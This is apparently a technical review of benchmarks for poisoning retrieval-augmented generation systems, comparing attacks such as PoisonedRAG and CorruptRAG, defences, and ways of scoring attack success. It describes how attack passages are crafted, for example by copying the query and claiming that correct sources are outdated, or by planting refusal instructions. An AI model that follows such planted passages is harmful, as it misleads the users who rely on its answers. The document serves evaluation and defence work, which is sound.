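RSB's default system uses the open embedding model Contriever to retrieve five passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini writes and judges the answers. On the original NQ collection, the seven targeted attacks had ASRs between 51% and 97%, and the three DoS attacks had ASRs between 59% and 87%. ASRs for the trigger-based attacks ranged from 0% to 99%.

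Access to the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attack. On NQ, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 64%, compared with 62% for the black-box version. On HotpotQA, MS MARCO and SQuAD, the white-box version had a slightly lower ASR than the black-box version.

A larger collection didn't protect the system. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 81% of queries in MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, a higher rate than in NQ's 2.7 million. An attack passage only has to outrank the few texts that closely match the query, so millions of unrelated texts don't make the attack harder.

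### Adding correct evidence

The expanded datasets test what happens when more of those close matches are correct. For each target query, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write passages that support the correct answer, five for the medium expansion and 30 for the large one. They put the query at the start of each passage to raise its similarity score. With 100 queries, this adds 500 or 3,000 passages to the collection. The queries stay the same, so any change in the ASR comes from the added passages.

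The medium expansion makes NQ's collection only 0.02% larger, but it reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's ASR from 62% to 11%, and the large expansion reduced it to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to work with a single passage, was less affected.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG (black-box): original | Medium | Large | CorruptRAG-AK: original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
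| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

RSB's retrieval scores help to explain the fall. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the five retrieved passages that came from the attacker, with recall, the share of the attacker's passages that the retriever returned. Both attacks reached an F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible only if the attacker planted exactly five passages per query. When the budget equals *k*, precision, recall and F1 all equal the attacker's share of the retrieved passages.

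On NQ, black-box PoisonedRAG's share of the slots fell from 96% to 48% after the medium expansion and to 19% after the large one. If the retriever were equally likely to pick any attack passage or added correct text, and these filled all five slots, the attacker's expected share would be 50% (5 of 10 texts) and then 14% (5 of 35), close to the measured shares. Both kinds of text begin with the same query, so the retriever ranks them similarly, and the side with more texts gets more slots.

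The generator's response to the mixture depends on the attack. In the large expansion of NQ, CorruptRAG-AK held 17% of the slots, slightly fewer than PoisonedRAG, but had an ASR of 20%, compared with 3% for PoisonedRAG. Its advantage must therefore come from its effect on the generator. The ASR of a related attack, CorruptRAG-AS, fell from 89% to 14% and then to 0% on NQ, mostly because the retriever seldom returned it. These results don't support the claim in RSB's introduction that CorruptRAG-AS stays effective when correct evidence is plentiful.

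The DoS attacks almost stopped working. The success rate of JamInject, which plants an instruction to refuse, fell from 85% to 3% in the medium expansion of NQ, and its passages filled only 6% of the slots. JamOracle, which uses a language model to write passages that provoke a refusal, fell from 87% to 5%, but its passages still filled 25% of the slots. So JamInject's passages rarely reached the generator, while JamOracle's often did, but the generator usually answered anyway.

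### Whether so much correct evidence is realistic

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a knowledge base can passively protect it. This is probably right for well-covered topics, but the expansions make the benefit look larger than it is.

The main problem is that each added text starts with the query, while real documents rarely begin with the exact question a user will type. Without the copied query, Zou and colleagues' false accounts filled only half as many retrieval slots on NQ, and correct texts would presumably lose some of their advantage too. RSB's test is closer to a case where a defender knows which questions the attacker will target and plants counter-passages using the attacker's method.

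The amount of supporting evidence is also unusual. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most queries, the clean system's top five results from the original NQ collection included only one supporting passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduced CorruptRAG, reports fewer than three supporting passages for most of the 50 NQ queries it examined. These queries are real Google searches. An obscure topic, or a company rule that appears only in the staff handbook, will probably have one supporting passage or none.

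For such topics, the original collections are the better guide, and they show much higher success rates. An attacker who can choose the question also has good reason to pick one with little evidence. An operator could ask a language model to write more correct texts, but if they all derive from one source document, they add no independent evidence and would repeat any error in it 30 times.

A fairer test would use the existing variation in how many supporting passages the collection has for each query. The builder runs every target query through the clean system, counts the supporting passages in the top-k, and reports a separate ASR for queries with none, one, two, and three or more. If some groups are too small, the builder can add correct texts written in ordinary prose that don't contain the query. Deliberately including questions about little-known people, places and products would also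 help, because a random sample of search queries will contain few such questions.

### One attack passage or several

CorruptRAG uses only one passage per query, which makes the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice. A single passage has to undermine the evidence around it to be effective, so after a copy of the query, it claims that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and presents the target answer as the latest finding. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG does not require, but can get it for most questions by asking the system beforehand.

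CorruptRAG-AS uses a fixed template for these claims. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the filled-in template as an ordinary factual statement, which is meant to make the passage affect related questions as well as the exact target query. As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker tests each draft and replaces it if it fails, here up to five times.

When each attack used one passage and GPT-4o-mini was the generator, the ASR on NQ was 97% for CorruptRAG-AS, 95% for CorruptRAG-AK, 85% for an injected instruction, and 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG. Both CorruptRAG versions also beat the other two attacks on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, where the injected instruction again beat PoisonedRAG. Raising *k* from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG's success.

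The paper argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only if the attack passages outnumber the correct ones. Its results contradict this, since a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 69% of NQ queries and 83% of HotpotQA queries. A likely reason is that the other four passages seldom all support the correct answer. If only one does, there are equal numbers of attack and correct passages, and the remaining three may not address the question.

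So a budget should be compared with the number of correct passages the generator will see, as well as with *k*. The paper's test of added correct evidence on NQ supports this:

| Attack, one passage per query | ASR on the original collection | ASR with added correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 69% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% | 81% |

CorruptRAG-AK's 81% is much higher than its 50% in RSB's medium expansion, even though the attacker in RSB planted five passages instead of one. The two experiments used different similarity measures, among other differences, so this doesn't mean that extra passages hurt the attacker. Without any added evidence, PoisonedRAG also scored higher with one passage here (69%) than with five in RSB (62%). To measure the effect of planting more passages, a tester has to vary their number within a single experiment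 and keep everything else fixed. Both papers also have the same lead author, so another team should check how well CorruptRAG resists correct evidence.

Retrieval F1 scores are hard to compare across papers that use different numbers of attack passages. With one attack passage and *k* slots, F1 cannot exceed 2/(*k* + 1), which is 0.33 for a top-five system. An F1 of 0.33 therefore means perfect retrieval in the CorruptRAG paper, but in RSB it would mean that most attack passages were missing from the retrieved results. The number of attack passages in the top-*k* is easier to compare.

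### Several attackers with different aims

RSB and the CorruptRAG paper both assume a single attacker per question. But several parties may each want a different false answer to a question about an election or a popular product. Chen and colleagues built the PoisonArena benchmark to test such competing attacks, using seven attack methods on NQ and MS MARCO.

In each round, the software picks a question and between two and seven attackers, and assigns each attacker a different wrong answer. All the attackers plant their passages, and the system's answer determines the winner. The round repeats with every possible assignment of answers to attackers. The simulation stops once the ranking of the methods has stayed the same for a set number of rounds.

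The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into a score. Each method *i* has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats method *j* is:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

| Method | ASR alone | ASR against rivals | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84% | 12% | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 74% | 8% | −0.23 |
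| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | −0.56 |

GASLITE, which uses the retriever's gradients to make its passages rank highly, is the clear winner, with a strength that implies an 87% chance of beating black-box PoisonedRAG. Retrieval seems to be the main difficulty for the other attacks. Black-box PoisonedRAG's retrieval F1 fell from 0.97 when used alone to 0.10 when competing with other attacks, whose passages pushed most of its own out of the top-k.

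Chen and colleagues emphasise that weaker methods can overtake stronger ones. For instance, AdvDecoding beat black-box PoisonedRAG in direct competition, despite having a much lower ASR alone. But the two methods' overall strengths imply only a 52% chance of this result. The fall in ASR when attackers compete is also partly arithmetic. If two equally good attackers want incompatible answers and one of them always succeeds, each has an ASR of 50%, although the system never gives the correct answer.

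The strengths also don't show how often the system answered correctly, which an operator needs to know. The model uses only rounds with both a winner and a loser, so a round in which every attacker fails doesn't affect the ranking. A competition test should therefore report that rate too, since low success for each attacker could mean either that the attackers cancelled each other out or that different attackers deceived the user in different rounds.

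A topic that attracts many attackers usually attracts many honest writers too, so competition among attackers and plentiful evidence probably occur together. An obscure topic is likely to have few of either, which is another reason to make one attacker and sparse evidence the standard test for such topics.

### The subject of the collection

All of RSB's datasets cover general knowledge. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) asked whether the same kind of attack works differently in a specialist collection. He compared 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for security professionals, with 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

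Thornton's attack uses two documents. One is mostly ordinary text that links a harmless subject to the attacker's, and the other contains the harmful instructions. He counts an attack as successful only if the retriever returns both documents for the target query and returns them for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. He calls the second condition stealth.

| Collection | Trials | *k* | Both documents retrieved | Stealth | Both conditions met |
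|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 9 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| FEVER Wikipedia | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| FEVER, sample of 2,000 articles | 25 | 5 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A larger run on Security Stack Exchange, with 50 attacks and a top-five list, retrieved both documents in 19 cases and met both conditions in three. Thornton's explanation is that words about bypassing a login are normal on a security site but stand out in an encyclopedia, so the planted documents turn up there for almost any security-related query.

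Competition between documents may explain the results better. An encyclopedia has few articles on login systems, and a sample of 2,000 has fewer still, so the planted documents could be the closest match for every security question because the collection contains nothing better. This would be the same effect that RSB produced by adding correct texts. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding ordinary security articles to the Wikipedia collection and checking whether the attack becomes stealthy again.

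Thornton describes the Wikipedia collection as its own defence because the overall success rate was 0%. That conclusion depends entirely on the stealth condition, because the retriever returned the harmful documents in every Wikipedia trial, which would count as complete success at the retrieval stage in most other benchmarks. Stealth matters if the operator monitors how often each document appears, but without that monitoring, a document that turns up for many harmless queries could do more damage.

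He also tried three attacks on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Attack documents prepared for other collections were never retrieved, while those optimised with the vendor system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. The embedding model changed along with the collection, so this doesn't show that the documents' subject matter made the difference. The study has small samples and a single author, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates for technical collections in general, but it gives operators a reason to test on their own documents.

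### Misinformation from the web

All of these tests use false passages written for the experiment. RAGuard, a 2025 fact-checking dataset by Linda Zeng and colleagues, instead uses misinformation that was already on the web. An unrelated defence, which filters retrieved passages by how unnatural they look and how similar they are, is also called RAGuard. To distinguish the two, Xu and colleagues call the dataset RAGuard-Bench and the defence RAGuard-Defense.

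Natural misinformation has some advantages as test material because people wrote it to persuade other people, and it carries no traces of an attack template or a particular language model. A defence therefore cannot rely on copied queries or machine-written prose to detect it.

Like the noise in RGB, however, natural misinformation is a poor substitute for an attack test because nobody designed it to beat a RAG system. The builder also cannot set a poison budget, since the number of misleading documents on a topic depends on what is already on the web. Zhang and colleagues therefore class RAGuard-Bench with tests of imperfect retrieval. It still gives a useful baseline for judging how much harm a deliberate attacker adds.

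A builder could also combine the two approaches by planting several differently worded versions of a false claim that is already circulating, then comparing the result with that of an invented claim of the same type. If the circulating claim succeeds more often, one possible reason is that it was in the generator's training data, which the builder can check by asking the question without documents.

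### Choosing the settings

| Design choice | Settings in these studies | For a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | 2,000 to 8.8 million documents | If the full collection is too expensive, keep every passage that ranks near a target query and thin out the rest |
| Density of correct evidence | Usually one supporting passage in the top five on NQ; five or 30 texts added per query in RSB | Count the supporting passages for each query in the clean run and report the ASR by group |
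| Poison budget | One passage in CorruptRAG, five in RSB | Report how many passages were planted and how many reached the top-k |
| Subject | Mostly Wikipedia; also web pages, security questions and vendor documentation | Use the operator's own documents and questions its users really ask |
| Origin of the false content | Language models, fixed templates, text optimised for the retriever, web misinformation | Label each passage by origin and report the results separately |

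Testing every combination of settings would take too many runs, but density and budget are worth varying together because the effect of each depends on the other. Testing three budgets (one, three and five passages) at three levels of correct evidence, with the other settings fixed, takes nine runs per attack. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4. At those prices, all nine runs would have cost about $90 with GPT-4o-mini and $3,500 with GPT-4.

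## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

Zou and colleagues formally define a targeted attack as successful when the response equals the target answer. Testers cannot apply this literally, because a response such as "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" gives the target answer but does not equal the string "Tim Cook". They need a rule for judging free text instead, and papers that all report an "ASR" use different rules.

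*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of attacks on language models in general, treats attack success as one way of measuring harmfulness, which nobody can observe directly. For RAG poisoning, the equivalent of harmfulness is roughly whether someone reading the answer would believe the false claim. The scoring rules below are all substitutes for observing that belief, and some are much better than others.

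### Four quantities called ASR

The invented library example shows how far the rules can differ. The golden passage says that Ellenford council voted to keep the library open until 8 pm, and the attack passage says 6 pm. Suppose the system replies, "The library stays open until 8 pm on weekdays. One document says 6 pm, but the others contradict it." This reply gives the reader the correct closing time and warns them about the false document.

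String matching finds "6 pm" in the answer and counts the attack as a success. An LLM judge (a language model that labels answers) counts the attack as a failure if it is instructed to check whether the answer endorses the target. SafeRAG measures the share of attack keywords that appear in the response. If its annotators had listed "6 pm" and "shorter hours" as keywords, this answer would score 50% because it contains only the first.

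*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourth quantity, defining ASR as one minus the mean score a judge gives the answers when comparing them with reference answers. The judge returns only true or false, so this is the share of answers judged wrong. The library answer is right, so it scores 0.

| Answer | String matching | Keyword share | Judged endorsement | One minus mean score |
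|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until 8 pm. One document says 6 pm, but the others contradict it." | Success | 50% | Failure | 0 |
| "The council chose shorter hours, until 6 pm." | Success | 100% | Success | 1 |
| "Until 7 pm." | Failure | 0% | Failure | 1 |
| "I don't know." | Failure | 0% | Failure | 1 |
| "Either 6 pm or 8 pm. The documents disagree." | Success | 50% | Depends on the criterion | Depends on the criterion |

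If ASR is calculated as one minus the mean score, every mistake and refusal counts as a successful attack, so a system that makes any mistakes would have an ASR above zero before anyone planted a passage. When Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 62% for black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ, 73% of the answers were not correct. The share of wrong answers is useful but should be called the error rate under attack. Wang, He and colleagues also excluded a small number of responses that their software could not parse. Testers who do this should report the number for each system, since a defence that often produces unreadable output could otherwise look safer than it is.

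A stricter string rule counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the target answer and does not contain the correct one. It handles the library answer properly but creates new errors, two of which are described in *PURPOSE* (2026), a paper on poisoning systems that try to resolve conflicting evidence. In one, the system listed both 1850 and 1851 as correct, depending on how one reads the question. The rule recorded a failed attack because the correct year was present, even though the system had also accepted the false one. In the other, the target answer was a longer phrase that included the correct answer, "midpiece". Any response containing the target answer therefore also contains the correct one, so the rule can never record a success. *PURPOSE* reports that both problems recur in this kind of system.

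String matching also misses target answers that the system paraphrases, and testers often use an LLM judge for that reason alone. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) rescored its main experiments with Phi-3-medium and found the same pattern of results as with string matching. This is good evidence that paraphrase had not distorted its comparisons. It does little to show whether systems repeated the attacker's answer only to reject it, because the judge, like the string rule, counted any response that included that answer as a success. A reader therefore has to check what the judge was asked, since an "LLM judge" may test whether a response includes the attacker's answer or whether it endorses it.

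### SafeRAG's multiple-choice scoring

SafeRAG's questions have answers with many parts, so checking for a single target string doesn't suit them. Liang and colleagues instead give an evaluator (they used DeepSeek) the response, labelled as a news summary, and a list of statements. Using only what the response contains, the evaluator must mark each statement as correct, incorrect or, if there isn't enough information to tell, indeterminate.

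For silver noise and white DoS, the statements are propositions that the builders extracted from the golden passages. Annotators distort some of these propositions. Of the 18 statements for the renminbi question, 15 are true and three have altered figures, such as a 61% chance of a small interest-rate cut changed to 62%. For inter-context conflict, the statements are the true and false versions of the disputed facts. In one item, they differ on whether a volunteer scheme will broaden or narrow its channels for participation.

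The scores compare the evaluator's labels with the annotators'. Let *T* be the set of true statements and T′ the set that the evaluator labels correct. Let *D* be the set of distorted statements and D′ the set it labels incorrect. With the usual definition of F1:

F1(correct) = 2|T ∩ T′| / (|T| + |T′|)

F1(incorrect) = 2|D ∩ D′| / (|D| + |D′|)

F1(avg) is the mean of the two, and a higher value is meant to indicate a safer system. Four invented responses to the renminbi question show how it behaves:

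| Response | True statements confirmed | Distorted statements caught | F1(correct) | F1(incorrect) | F1(avg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every fact and figure | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound summary without the figures | 10 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Repeats only the point about the dollar index | 2 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

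This scoring detects partial damage, which string matching can't do, but it also gives short answers lower scores. The sound summary contains no errors but scores 0.40, because half of F1(avg) depends on three statements about exact figures. A low score can mean that an attack removed facts or that the model writes short answers, so F1(avg) is only meaningful when compared with the same system's score without an attack.

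Liang and colleagues report close agreement between these scores and human judgement. For silver noise and white DoS, agreement was 89.97% on F1(correct) and 96.22% on F1(incorrect), and for conflicts it was 99.10% and 98.48%. Agreement on the keyword-based ASR was 95.65% for conflicts and 100% for soft ads and white DoS. They give neither the number of answers checked nor a correction for chance agreement, so it is hard to tell how reliable these percentages are.

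The benchmark's two kinds of score sometimes contradict each other, so its results should be read with caution. Among eight generators tested on conflicts, ChatGLM 6B had the best multiple-choice score (0.60) but the worst keyword score, with an ASR of 45%. A model that reports both versions of a fact and identifies the right one would produce this combination. On white DoS, GPT-4 had a keyword ASR of 84%, which should mean that it refused 84% of the questions. A bare refusal confirms no statements and should score 0, so the average multiple-choice score should have been at most about 0.16, but it was 0.48. Many of the responses counted as refusals must therefore have contained a good part of the answer, perhaps after repeating the planted warning. That is hard to reconcile with the 100% human agreement on this task, unless the people checked only for the refusal wording.

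DeepSeek, which had helped to write the data, also graded the answers of all eight generators, including its own. The multiple-choice scores show no obvious favouritism, as DeepSeek came fourth on noise, fifth on conflicts and sixth on DoS. But it might have scored even lower under another evaluator, and rescoring the stored answers with a second model would be an easy way to check.

### Mention and endorsement

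Dahal and Xiong (2026) provide the clearest evidence on string matching in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They scored the same saved answers by string matching and with an LLM judge. They ran PoisonedRAG on 100 queries each from HotpotQA and NQ, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and five retrieved passages. Each query was run with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, giving four matched conditions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified each answer as endorsing the target, not endorsing it, or uncertain.

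They tested adapted versions of two published defences. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and asks the model to resolve any remaining conflict using its own knowledge. KeywordAgg, which is based on a defence called RobustRAG, gets an answer from each passage separately and combines them by their keywords. The third defence was just an added instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. With one attack passage per query, the counts per 100 queries were:

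| Dataset | Defence | Contains the target string | Judged to endorse the target | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | Added instruction | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| NQ | None | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| NQ | KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| NQ | Added instruction | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| NQ | TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

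On HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears to have no effect under string matching, with 60 successful attacks both with and without it, but judged endorsement falls from 35 to 11. On NQ, KeywordAgg does better than TrustRAG under string matching, with 42 successful attacks against TrustRAG's 46, but worse under the judge, with 20 against TrustRAG's 7.

Both results hold even if all of TrustRAG's uncertain answers were really endorsements. On NQ, its 11 uncertain answers would raise its count to 18, still below KeywordAgg's 20. On HotpotQA, its count would be 21, compared with at least 35 without a defence.

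Dahal and Xiong also read the 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string label. In 20 pairs the target string had disappeared, and they confirmed that the defence had stopped the attack in 16 of these. In the other 20 the string had appeared, which would normally count as a failure caused by the defence, but they confirmed only six such failures. In the remaining 14, the answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

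TrustRAG is especially prone to this error because its answers tend to include explanations. Its median answer to a separate set of ordinary questions was about 170 words long. If a defence makes the model discuss suspicious documents openly, the model will keep using the attacker's words, so string matching penalises the defence for behaviour that an operator would probably want.

String matching can also understate the harm done by a bad defence. The added instruction raised the HotpotQA count by 12 under string matching but by 26 under the judge, partly because many undefended answers already contained the target without endorsing it. Even with no attack, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the target string, compared with 2 on NQ. HotpotQA includes questions that ask the system to choose between two named things, so a correct answer may well name both.

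String matching takes little computation, gives the same result every time, and works reasonably well when the system returns only a name or a date. Evaluators can sensibly use it to find answers worth reading, then base the reported ASR on whether they endorse the attacker's claim.

### How far to trust the judge

To estimate how often their LLM judge makes mistakes, Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 outputs themselves without seeing which model, defence or condition had produced them. Five had no defined target. The judge had given a definite yes or no on 69 of the other 95, and it agreed with the human label on 64 of those 69 (93%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74. If the 26 uncertain labels count as disagreements, agreement falls to 64 of 95 (67%).

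The first figure describes how often the judge is right when it gives a definite label, and the second how often it gives a usable label at all. Neither estimates its accuracy on the whole experiment, because Dahal and Xiong deliberately oversampled difficult cases, such as answers whose labels had changed and answers the judge marked as uncertain. The judge was weaker at deciding whether an answer was correct, agreeing with people on 50 of 68 definite labels, with a kappa of 0.40. A judge may therefore be good enough to measure endorsement but not accuracy, even on the same answers.

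*ToxicRAG* reports a more favourable check of its judge. Three researchers labelled 300 answers, 100 from each of three datasets, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 285 (95%). The judge's only options were true and false, and the sample doesn't seem to have favoured hard cases, so this result is not evidence that the judge is better than Dahal and Xiong's. *ToxicRAG* also notes that people and models may make the same errors.

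Its confusion matrices are more informative than the overall agreement. On HotpotQA, the judge counted 78 successful attacks and the people 75, so the errors nearly cancelled out. But the judge had passed 5 of the 25 answers that people considered failed attacks, a false-positive rate of 20%. This matters little when most attacks succeed and a great deal when a defence stops most of them. If π is the true success rate, the expected result is:

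measured ASR = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, here 73 of 75, and FPR is the false-positive rate. If the true ASR were 5%, the ASR measured with this judge would be about 24%. This estimate is rough because 25 answers are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely, but it shows why testers should audit the judge on defended systems as well as undefended ones.

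Comparisons between systems are least reliable when the judge's errors differ from one system to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems have the same true success rate but expected ASRs of 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. This can happen even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems. The paper also cites a real case from tests of harmful requests, in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this error with other models. TrustRAG's long discussions of suspicious evidence could cause a similar problem in RAG tests, so an audit should report the judge's errors separately for each defence.

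### Small samples and shared passages

Most of these experiments use 100 queries per setting. The Wilson interval is a standard way of showing how much an observed rate *p* from *n* queries could differ from the underlying rate. For 95% confidence, z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 60 successes in 100 queries, the Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 69%. It is safer than the simpler margin of error when the success rate is very low or very high. If no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the simpler formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the system can't be attacked, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

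Zhang and colleagues ran each RSB test five times and did not report the variance because it was small. Five runs of the same 100 queries measure how much the generator's answers vary between runs, but not how much the ASR would change with another 100 queries, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty.

These formulas also assume that the queries are independent, and in poisoning tests they often aren't. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, the queries share attack passages in groups of ten. If one group's passages are unusually persuasive or rank unusually high, several of its results will change together, so 100 queries provide less information than 100 independent ones would. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results in a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 100 queries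 provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 60% ASR grows from about 10 points to 13.

Grouped resampling, or a cluster bootstrap, takes this into account. With ten groups of ten queries, the software draws ten groups at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the queries in each. It then recalculates the difference between the two systems. After thousands of these draws, it reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. Each query's answers from both systems stay together, so an unusually hard question counts equally often for both.

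Dahal and Xiong used this method to compare defences. On NQ with one attack passage, the judge gave definite labels to both TrustRAG and KeywordAgg on 77 queries, and TrustRAG's endorsement rate on these was 14.3 percentage points lower (interval 3.9 to 24.3), so its advantage is probably real but could be small. TrustRAG appeared to have no effect on HotpotQA under string matching, but the interval ran from −12 to 13 points, so even by that measure the data could not show that the defence did nothing. For single rates they used ordinary Wilson intervals, which ignore the groups and so are probably somewhat too narrow.

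Ten groups are few for this method, so its intervals are also approximate. Adding groups helps more than enlarging them. If all the queries depend on the same planted text, as in a trigger-based attack, there is only one group and nothing to resample, so the tester has to write more attacks.

### A scoring protocol

The following procedure needs only a judge model and a few hours of reading.

1. Write the success criterion as one sentence before running the test, for example "the answer asserts that the library closes at 6 pm". Decide how to treat an answer that accepts both the true and the false claim, and give it its own label if it is likely to be common.
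2. Label endorsement, correctness and refusal separately. One of Dahal and Xiong's questions asks which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship. The correct answer was Sohrai, the attacker's was Pongal, and the system named a third festival. That is a wrong answer and a failed targeted attack. For a DoS attack, the refusal label decides success, and it should not cover answers that repeat a warning and then answer anyway.
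3. Let the judge say "uncertain", and report the ASR twice, with the uncertain answers counted as failures and then as successes. If two defences change places between the two versions, the test hasn't separated them.
4. Show the judge the question, the correct answer with its accepted variants, the target answer and the response, but not the name of the defence. Avoid using a model that is also being tested.
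5. Fix the judge's version and settings. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) publishes its full judge prompt with a version number and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It also fixes the random seed, sets the temperature to zero and makes the judge give its evidence and reason with each verdict. An open model is preferable where it is accurate enough, since a provider can withdraw a hosted one. Zhang and colleagues could no longer run PaLM 2, the generator in the original PoisonedRAG tests.
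6. Have people label a random sample from each system without knowing which system produced which answer, and use it to estimate the judge's error rates. Add a second sample of uncertain answers and of answers on which the judge and string matching disagree, and report it separately. If 95 of 100 random labels agree, the Wilson interval for the agreement rate is still 89% to 98%.
7. Report the number of queries, the number of groups that share attack passages, and an interval for every difference that supports a conclusion.
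8. Store the complete responses and the intermediate outputs. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers. This put its string-match count on HotpotQA at 23 with one attack passage and 26 with five. Because the full text was still in the raw logs, they could rescore it without running the models again, and the counts rose to 60 and 91.

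## Measuring the retriever, the filter and the language model separately

An operator can't tell from an attack success rate (ASR) of 45% which component to fix. The retriever may rank attack passages too highly, the filter may let them through, or the generator may repeat whatever it reads. A tester can find out by adding the attack passages at different points in the system, or by following each passage through a single run and recording where it stopped.

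### Injection at three points

For SafeRAG, Liang and colleagues added the same attack passages at three points and compared the results.

| Injection point | What the tester does | What the attack still has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Adds the attack passages to the collection | Retriever, filter and generator |
| Retrieved passages | Puts them into the retriever's output | Filter and generator |
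| Filtered passages | Puts them into the filter's output | Generator |

Injecting into the knowledge base tests the whole system, and most attackers could use only this one of the three injection points. Injecting into the filtered passages shows how the generator handles an attack passage that it is certain to receive. The difference in attack success rate between two neighbouring injection points roughly measures the effect of the component between them. For example, if an attack succeeds on 75% of queries when injected after the filter but on only 56% when injected before it, the filter stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

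To inject attack passages late, SafeRAG's software removes just enough of the lowest-ranked passages to make room, then puts the attack passages at the front of the list. This makes an attack look more dangerous than it would be in a complete system, because the attack passage is always included, ranks first regardless of its similarity score, and may displace a golden passage. For conflicts, soft ads and DoS, SafeRAG retrieves only two passages by default, so a single attack passage replaces half of the list.

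The results fit this, as those three attack types did the most damage when injected into the filtered passages, less in the retrieved passages and least in the knowledge base. The retriever missed about half of the silver noise passages added to the knowledge base.

A late-injection score is still useful to a team choosing a generator, as long as the team describes it as the success rate for passages that reach the generator. However, the risk could exceed this score. A compressor could restate a false claim in neutral words, removing the odd phrasing that might have led the generator to reject it, and a test that bypasses the compressor would miss this effect.

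### Following 100 queries through the system

Suppose a tester plants one attack passage for each of 100 queries. The retriever returns the passage for 80 of them, the passage passes the filter for 60, and the language model's answer changes to the attacker's for 45.

| Component | Queries on which the attack reached it | Queries on which the attack got past it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
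| Filter | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Generator | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |

The ASR is the product of the three rates:

ASR = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45

Each rate counts only the queries on which the attack reached that component. Dividing all three counts by 100 would give 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, which would make the generator look more resistant than the filter, although each stopped a quarter of the attacks it received. If the tester had injected all the passages directly into the generator's context, the expected ASR would have been 75%, assuming that the 40 passages that never reached the generator were as persuasive as the 60 that did.

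The rates for later components are less certain because they rest on fewer queries. With 45 successes in 60 queries, the Wilson interval for the generator's rate runs from 63% to 84%. Late injection reduces this uncertainty because all 100 queries then test the generator.

When the attacker plants several passages per query, the tester also has to define what counts as reaching a component. In its tests of adaptive attackers, *GuardRAG* (2026), a paper on filtering passages after retrieval, counts an attempt as reaching the system only if at least three attack documents enter the top ten. Requiring only one would give a higher retrieval rate and, usually, a lower rate for the generator.

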